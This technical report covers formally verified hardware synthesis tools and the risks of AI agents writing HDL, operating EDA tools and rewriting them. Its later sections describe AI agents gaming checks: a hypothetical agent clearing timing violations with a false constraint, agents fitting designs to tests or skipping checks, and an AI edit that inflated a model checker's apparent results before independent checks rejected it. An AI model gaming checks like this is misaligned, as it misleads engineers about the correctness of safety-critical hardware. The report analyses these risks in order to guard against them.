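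For each block of operations, the checker works out formulas for the final contents of the registers and memory, one set for the original block and one for the scheduled version. If it cannot show that the two sets match, Vericert rejects the schedule and stops the translation, so a bug in the scheduler cannot produce a wrong circuit.

A hyperblock combines both branches of an "if" statement into one block and attaches a condition to each operation. Operations can then be merged. For example, "if *p*, add" followed by "if not *p*, add" can become a single unconditional addition. The checker must take the conditions into account to verify such changes, so it includes a SAT solver, which the researchers also proved correct in Coq.

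With the added proofs, Vericert became three times as large. Merging branches into hyperblocks brought little of the benefit. A simpler scheduler, which does not merge branches, produced circuits that took only 8% longer to run and were 31% smaller. The simpler scheduler would probably be the better choice for a safety function.

### Speed and size

The table compares the proved tools with ordinary ones. Each Vericert row gives averages or medians over a set of numerical programs.

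| Proved tool | Ordinary tool | Running time of the circuit | Size of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutsig, averaging filter | Vivado 2018.2 | not compared | 32 lookup tables against 29 |
| Lutsig, short summing program | Vivado 2018.2 | not compared | 1,087 lookup tables against 59 |
| Vericert, 2021 | LegUp 4.0 | 27 times as long, or twice without division | 1.1 times as large |
| Vericert with hyperblocks, 2024 | Bambu, default settings | 3.6 times as long | 1.7 times as large |
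| Vericert with hyperblocks, 2024 | Bambu, most optimisations off | 1.57 times as long | 1.2 times as large |

Lutsig did badly on the summing program because it turns each case statement into a series of full-width comparisons. Vericert's 2021 result was poor because its circuits completed every division in a single clock cycle, which limited their average clock speed to 13 MHz, compared with 111 MHz for LegUp.

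Both problems come from missing optimisations, not from proof itself. The scheduler more than halved Vericert's running times without adding anything that users have to trust, which supports this view. But someone has to prove each new optimisation correct or write a proved checker for it, so the gap will close slowly. The gap matters less for small safety functions, where a few extra lookup tables are acceptable.

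### Which Verilog does the proof describe?

A proof needs an exact definition of the source language, but Verilog's standard defines only how a simulator should behave. Synthesis tools follow some different conventions, such as replacing the unknown value X with 0 or 1. A tool that does this cannot be proved correct under the standard's meaning of X.

The standard's rules for X also produce odd results. If one bit of *a* is unknown, then *a* − *a* is unknown, although every real circuit would give zero. Lööw therefore changed the definition so that assigning X to a variable stores an arbitrary 0 or 1. This makes the proof possible, but the theorem applies to a language slightly different from standard Verilog.

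Even a small subset is easy to misread. Take two lines that mix delayed and immediate assignments, with *a* and *b* both starting at 0:

```
if (a) b <= 0;
b = 1;
```

The first line does nothing because *a* is 0, so *b* should become 1. A tool writer might reasonably decide that delayed assignments always override immediate ones. The tool would then turn the first line into a circuit that selects 0 if *a* is 1 and the old value of *b* otherwise. That circuit would override the second line, leaving *b* at 0. Lutsig rejects such designs, while Yosys, as of 2021, mistranslated some of them without warning.

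Other Verilog constructs make sense only as descriptions of hardware, and *Reconciling Verified-Circuit Development and Verilog Development* (Lööw, 2022) examines how to fit them into a synthesis tool that has been proved correct. For example, a block meant to describe logic without memory may read a variable before assigning it a new value, as in the *accum* code that Verilator simulated wrongly. A real circuit would need memory to do this, so a synthesis tool may stop, issue a warning or build a circuit that behaves differently from the simulation. Such a mismatch would be a bug in a software compiler, but hardware designers sometimes expect it from synthesis.

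More recent projects prove parts of other translators correct. *A Formally Verified Procedure for Width Inference in FIRRTL* (2026) covers the step that works out number widths in FIRRTL, a language that hardware tools use to exchange designs. *Let it Flow* (2026) presents a compilation framework, proved correct, for asynchronous dataflow, in which operations start when their data arrive. In July 2025, Wickerson reported that Lööw was still building a logic-synthesis tool with a proof of correctness. Wickerson also described Vera, an equivalence checker proved correct in Coq, which had verified 44 of 60 benchmark circuits within a few minutes each.

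### Validating a converter on real designs

Kubavat's recent work on svcc, which converts SystemVerilog to SystemC, measures how many real designs translation validation can handle. The improved check rewrites the generated C++ as SystemVerilog with every width change made explicit. It then pairs the registers in this version with those in the source and compares the two versions over one clock tick, as a combinational equivalence checker does.

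C++ leaves some operations undefined, such as a signed sum or product that is too large for its type. For each of these, the check adds a one-bit alarm, and a solver must prove that the alarm never goes off. The check exposed a mistake in a reference program that Kubavat had written by hand. The program multiplied two 16-bit numbers, which C++ first converts to signed 32-bit numbers with a maximum of 2,147,483,647, but the product can be as large as 65,535 × 65,535 = 4,294,836,225. Tests with one compiler had never revealed the problem.

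The check proved 45 of Kubavat's own 50 designs and reported the other five as outside its scope. Of 2,184 modules from 16 open-source projects, 1,185 converted successfully and matched the simulator Verilator in random tests. The check proved 600 of these, and just over half of the 600 had no registers. Most of the other 585 used features that the check does not cover, such as several clocks. Successful proofs typically took the solver 28 milliseconds.

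The check reported 45 failures, but none was a real difference between source and translation. A project that relies on translation validation therefore needs a plan for designs that the checker can neither prove nor disprove.

A successful proof can also miss errors, because the check does not model the order in which SystemC runs different parts of a design. Kubavat confirmed that the check accepts a model in which a copied clock makes registers update slightly late, an error that only simulation would catch.

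### Why the proofs stop before the chip

Lutsig's theorem covers the process only as far as the netlist. Vivado then places and routes the circuit and generates the bitstream. Lööw expects translation validation to work for these steps too, but has not investigated it in detail. A validator would need a formal description of the chip's switches and of what each bit in the bitstream controls, and vendors keep most of this information secret. The bitstream comparison by McKendrick and colleagues could be a starting point, but the program that performs it has not been proved correct and depends on third-party descriptions of the chip.

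Timing must be checked separately, because Lutsig's theorem measures time in clock ticks and assumes that every signal arrives before the next tick. A layout that is too slow breaks this assumption without changing the netlist. *CktFormalizer* (2026), which describes AI agents that write circuits in Lean, likewise leaves timing and post-synthesis changes to other checks.

Lutsig implements addition with CARRY4 blocks, and the unconfirmed place-and-route bug that FUZNET found in Vivado involves the same type of block. Proving the netlist correct would not protect against that bug.

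### Can AI make the proofs cheaper?

Most of the work in building a verified tool goes into proofs. Vericert took about 18 person-months, 15 of which went into proofs. Its proofs about reading and writing memory fill 1,189 lines, partly because C addresses single bytes while the circuit's memory stores 32-bit words. If AI had written every proof without human effort, the work would have fallen to about three person-months.

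Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are an ideal task for language models because a proof checker rejects invalid ones and the model can try again. This is convincing for the proof itself, but a proof checker cannot establish that the theorem is the one the engineer needed, as the filter that turns readings of 100 into 36 shows.

Progress in using AI to prove software correct has been fast. According to *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), a 2025 study of a verified file system found that language models could prove only 38% of a sample of its theorems. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes how a researcher built a proved compiler with the AI coding tool Claude Code. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents helped move CompCert, the compiler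 on which Vericert is based, from Coq to Lean in six weeks. Those agents had an existing proof to follow, but there would be none for a new synthesis tool.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent result, in which Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks.

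A proof of this kind would do little to prevent mis-synthesis, because a synthesiser can widen 191 to 959 and still finish normally without any memory error. To rule out that bug, the proof must show that the netlist behaves like its source, which requires formal definitions of Verilog and of the chip's elements. Claude's success with the libraries is good evidence that AI can produce long proofs, but it does not show that proving a synthesiser correct would take as little effort.

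No published project seems to have used AI to prove a complete synthesis or place-and-route tool correct. The closely related *Rtl2lean* (2026) translates RTL designs into Lean and uses a language model to help prove properties of them, with 403 theorems for six designs. The theorems cover only the designs, so an unproved synthesiser could still turn a proved design into a faulty netlist.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a set of programs and a chip design, produced with AI in seven days, that link a theorem to a physical layout sent for manufacture. Its compiler has been proved correct, but it translates programs into processor instructions and does not turn Verilog into gates.

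AI could help most with gaps that mainly need more labour, such as Lutsig's missing Verilog features and Vericert's missing optimisations. No AI can write a proof about an FPGA's bitstream without a description of what the bits do. Such a proof would be the equivalent of Anthropic's proofs, which concern the compiled code of each library and so do not depend on the compiler being correct.

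## What changes when AI writes the design or the tool?

Engineers use language models to write HDL, run EDA tools and rewrite the tools' code. Researchers have measured how often AI-written designs fail and have caught AI-made errors in tool code. But no study seems to have measured whether synthesis tools mistranslate AI-written HDL more often than handwritten HDL.

### AI-written HDL

In the largest test, *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026), Fu, Karri and colleagues gave 32 language models five attempts at each of 202 Verilog tasks, for a total of 32,320 attempts. Each design had to pass parsing in Icarus Verilog, synthesis in Yosys and a simulation test.

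In 195 cases, or 0.6% of attempts, Yosys failed on a design that Icarus had accepted. The most common causes were syntax errors that Icarus had missed, missing modules, and code that works only in a simulator, such as a loop with no fixed limit. Each time, the tool stopped without producing a netlist, so the failures are no more dangerous than a crash. One small open model, Mistral-Nemo, accounted for 57 of the failures. The tests date from early 2026, and newer models probably do better.

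Fu and colleagues do not describe comparing the finished netlists with their sources, so their results cannot reveal a mis-synthesis. Solt and Razavi found translation bugs in code beyond basic handwritten Verilog, but they used random test circuits. Zheng and colleagues deliberately had GPT-4 write rare constructs. Neither study shows what a model writes when an engineer asks for a design such as a heater cut-off.

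Ordinary AI-written code can trigger a synthesis bug. The mis-syntheses that Zhang and colleagues reported involve shifts, bit selection, comparisons and sign extension. These operations are common in ordinary designs, so a model that imitates human Verilog will use them too.

The risk may be higher when a model optimises a design for a particular tool. In *CktEvo* (2026), language models tried to make existing designs smaller and faster by rewriting the logic in supposedly equivalent ways until the tool produced a better circuit. One of these changes replaced Verilog's immediate assignments with delayed ones. The two are interchangeable only in some places, and Lööw found that Yosys mistranslated some code that mixed them. DeepSeek-v3, one of the models, reduced area multiplied by delay by an average of only 1.77%, and the resulting code may suit only one tool.

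*From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026) comes closest to direct evidence of a tool problem. AI models wrote C programs, which an HLS tool turned into Verilog. The few designs that passed simulation all passed synthesis for one FPGA family, but only 47% of them passed for another, because the two synthesis back ends handled the generated Verilog differently. However, the HLS tool wrote that Verilog, not the AI models, and a failed synthesis run doesn't show that a back end produces incorrect circuits.

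A more common problem is a wrong design that every tool translates correctly. *CktFormalizer* describes an AI-written block of eight flip-flops that should have had an asynchronous reset, which takes effect immediately instead of at the next clock tick. The design passed a style check, synthesis, and place and route, but gave wrong outputs in 44 of 436 simulation samples. An equivalence check would not have caught the error, because the netlist matched the faulty source.

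AI could also remove redundancy before synthesis begins. *SymRTLO* (2025) describes a system that rewrites RTL to improve it, then checks the result with AI-written tests and a proof of equivalence. If such a system merged the three copies of a TMR register, both checks could pass, because the circuit's outputs would be the same when no fault occurs. No one has reported this happening, but merging the copies makes the circuit smaller, so optimizing for size favors it.

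If the same model writes the HDL for both redundant channels, it may misread the requirement the same way in each. This too is conjecture, but a team that relies on design diversity should not count two designs from one model as independent.

### Agents that operate the tools

*Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey of AI agents in chip design, lists products from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. *MCP4EDA* (2025) describes an agent that writes synthesis scripts, reads the resulting timing and area figures, and adjusts the optimisation steps. In one example, it improved timing by 0.05 nanoseconds and reduced area by 1.4%. Some of the HLS bugs appeared only under particular settings, and an agent that searches this way may try combinations that few customers have used.

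Tieu, Jana and colleagues (2026), in *EDATracer*, measured how well agents understand what the tools produce. They synthesised 2,787 open-source designs with Synopsys Design Compiler and wrote 90 questions about the source files, logs, netlists and reports. Their own system, EDATracer, first organises the files into a searchable graph. People graded each answer from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counted as a pass. The table gives the share of passes on a single attempt:

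| Agent and model | All questions | Questions that need reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| EDATracer, Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 88.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.7% | 85.3% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| EDATracer, GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 80.7% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.4 | 76.2% | 71.3% |
| EDATracer, Qwen 3.5-9B | 58.9% | 36.0% |

Even the best combination failed about one reasoning question in nine. Newer models have replaced these, so current agents may be more accurate. But a company that cannot send its designs to an outside service may have to run a small model like Qwen, which did far worse. The questions also test only whether an agent can read the files correctly, not whether it makes safe decisions.

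An agent can probably damage a chip most easily by setting a wrong timing constraint. Suppose the heater cut-off has a clock that ticks every 20 nanoseconds, and the result of the comparison takes 26 nanoseconds to reach *trip*. The timing report shows a margin of 20 − 26 = −6 nanoseconds. An agent told to clear all violations could redesign the comparison, or it could add a line to the constraints file that allows the signal two ticks, which changes the reported margin to 40 − 26 = +14 nanoseconds.

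That exception is valid only if the circuit really waits two ticks before it uses the result. If it doesn't, *trip* may store an outdated value. Equivalence checking and simulation without delays would still pass, because the logic has not changed. Place and route could leave the path too long for one tick, and the cut-off might fail only on a slow chip at high temperature. The example is hypothetical, but missing and wrong constraints were already the most common cause of trouble on the circuit boards in the FAA study.

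The program that built the EDATracer dataset takes a shortcut of this kind. When it cannot find a design's clock, it adds a virtual one so that timing analysis can run. It counts a synthesis run as successful if the log is complete and the circuit's area is not zero. This is reasonable for a research dataset. In a product, the virtual clock would leave the paths between registers with no timing limit to violate, because it is not connected to any register.

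An agent can also dismiss a warning that matters. If 20 of a project's 10,000 warnings point to real faults and the agent overlooks 5% of those, one fault remains. That might still be better than the helmet-display team's result, since the team left most of its warnings unread. Tieu and colleagues caution that a warning is useful only if the system links it to the right design and tool run.

*Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) describes a tool that gave an AI pipeline a false pass. A language model repaired faulty Verilog, and the open-source program SymbiYosys tried to prove that the result had the required properties. The researchers kept those properties in a separate module and attached it with the `bind` command. Yosys 0.61 discarded the module and reported only that it had removed an unused module. SymbiYosys then had no properties to check, so it passed the design whether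 or not it was correct.

The researchers confirmed the problem by inserting the same properties directly into the faulty design, which then failed. The only clue in the original run was a routine notice, so an agent that looked only at the final result would have accepted the design.

*Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) warns that an agent with full access to test results may fit its design to the tests instead of the intended behaviour, though the paper does not measure this risk. Adding tools is not an easy remedy, since *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) found that giving agents a synthesis tool and a style checker, on top of a compiler and simulator, helped only marginally.

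### Agents that rewrite the tools

In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) had AI agents rewrite parts of ABC, an open-source program that Yosys uses to optimise logic. Their version of ABC has more than 1.2 million lines of code. One agent planned the changes and three others each worked on a different part. People intervened only after more than ten failed attempts in a row. The resulting tool produced circuits whose area multiplied by delay was about 8% lower, and the AI use cost roughly $2,400.

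After every change, the system ran the new code on benchmark designs and used ABC's equivalence checker to compare each circuit before and after optimisation. It rejected the change if any pair was not equivalent. Yu and Ren report no wrong circuits getting past this check, but they say that attempts at entirely new algorithms often failed, sometimes because of subtle errors that the agents could not fix.

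The check is useful, but it covers only the benchmarks. If a new rule is wrong for one design in 1,000, a set of 100 designs has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing the error. Yu and Ren mention neither fuzzing nor a second checker. One agent worked in a directory that contains part of the equivalence checker in the public version of ABC. There is no sign that the agent changed the checker, but using one from outside ABC would have removed the doubt.

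Miao, Hu and colleagues (2026) took that precaution in *IC3-Evolve*, and it mattered. They had AI improve a model checker, a program that tries to prove that a circuit can never reach a forbidden state. If the model checker succeeds, it must output a certificate, which is a condition on the values in the circuit's registers. A separate program checks that the condition holds at the start, that each clock tick preserves it, and that no forbidden state satisfies it. If the model checker finds a way to reach a forbidden state, a simulator replays the steps.

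During the campaign, the AI proposed a change that appeared to let the tool solve nine more problems. The change would have become the new version if performance were the only test, but it failed the independent checks and the system rejected it. Miao and colleagues do not say how many of the nine answers were wrong, and a correct answer with a defective certificate would also have failed. Still, this is the clearest measured case of an AI edit that improved a checking tool's apparent performance while making the tool less trustworthy.

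With the accepted changes, the final version solved 94 of 100 new problems, compared with 85 for the original program with the same SAT solver. On 302 industrial problems, it solved 225 instead of 198. The trials covered only a sample of circuits, so users can stay protected by checking the certificate for every proof they rely on.

In *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026), Ghose, Jang and colleagues gave correctness less attention. Their agent rewrote parts of OpenROAD, an open-source program for laying out ASICs, and the new code shortened the wiring by up to 5.9%. The researchers switched off the equivalence check for the wiring tests, which is defensible if the new code only moves elements around. But in a separate experiment on power, the agent's code also removed buffers and swapped gates, and the paper describes no equivalence check there either. It leaves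 formal verification to future work.

Ghose and colleagues also found a wiring mistake in one of the public test designs that made the flow drop a whole block from the netlist. The agents had not caused the mistake, but it shows a weakness of scoring a tool by wire length and power, since a circuit with a missing part may score well on both.

Zheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Invocation to Source-Mechanism Exploration*, also had agents rewrite OpenROAD. To protect their scoring system, they let the agents edit only certain placement code and rejected any version that altered or bypassed the tests. They explain that an unrestricted agent could change the scripts, skip the checks or report results from an outdated program. Their tests covered wire length, running time and whether the placement was legal, but not timing or the final checks before manufacture.

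They also created a separate version of the tool for each design. On average, this shortened the estimated wiring by 1.78%. If manufacturers adopted this practice, each version would have one user and one design, so nobody else would run into its bugs.

Some open-source projects restrict AI-written code. YosysHQ's *Interim LLM Policy* calls the company's projects "critical infrastructure" and asks people not to submit AI-generated changes, though it generally accepts AI-assisted code if a human author can explain and defend it. The *Large Language Model Contribution Policy* of LibreLane, an open-source chip-design flow, rejects submissions by AI agents. Neither policy can stop a company from using AI to modify its own copy, and customers of closed tools usually cannot tell who or what wrote the code.

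### Who assesses the AI?

IEC 61508 classifies tools by what their errors could do, so its classes also suit AI. The table is an interpretation of the general rules, not a ruling by an authority.

| What the AI does | Likely class | Check that does not rely on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writes or rewrites RTL | T3, can introduce an error | Review and tests based on the requirements |
| Writes synthesis scripts or timing constraints | T3 | Review of every exception, then tests of the chip at extreme temperatures |
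| Sorts or dismisses warnings | T2, can miss an error | Human review of a sample, simulation and hardware tests |
| Rewrites a synthesis tool | The result is a new T3 tool | Equivalence check of each netlist with an unmodified checker |

In aviation, independently checking the output is probably the only practical way to get a language model through a DO-254 assessment. Past use of one model is weak evidence about its successor, and a tool rewritten for a single design has no past use to cite. For the same reasons, it would be hard to accumulate the 18 months of use that IEC 61508 suggests for a proven tool.

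ISO 13485 may require medical manufacturers to revalidate a model after it changes. But if they use the model through an online service, the provider may update it without their noticing. The same prompt can also produce different Verilog on different days, so the project should archive and verify the Verilog itself.

No equivalence checker can compare AI-written RTL with a requirement written in English. If the same model writes the design and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding of the requirement, so someone has to derive at least some of the tests from it independently.

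### Can AI make checking affordable?

The best argument that AI lowers the risk is that it can do checks that teams skip for lack of time. It can write test benches and formal properties, read every warning, and investigate failures. In *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, the language model repaired a real fault in an arithmetic unit, and a solver proved the repair correct once the researchers had worked around the `bind` problem. YosysHQ encourages users to have AI reduce a failing design to a minimal example. In the HLS study, many failing programs went unexplained because the researchers lacked time to reduce them.

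*BugGen 2.0* (Luu, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses AI to check how well a test bench catches bugs. An ordinary program selects a line of RTL and a type of mistake, and a language model writes the faulty version. The team then runs its test bench to see whether it detects the bug. On five designs with three models, the system produced every requested bug, using roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for each. That is few enough that a small company could plant hundreds of bugs.

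The bugs that Luu and colleagues set aside may be the most useful ones for a safety-related project. Their system keeps a bug only if it makes at least two tests fail. In one run on an encryption circuit, 140 sets of changes met that standard, while another 23 compiled but caused fewer than two failures. Some of the 23 may have been harmless, but any that changed the circuit's behaviour without failing a test would point to a gap in the test bench.
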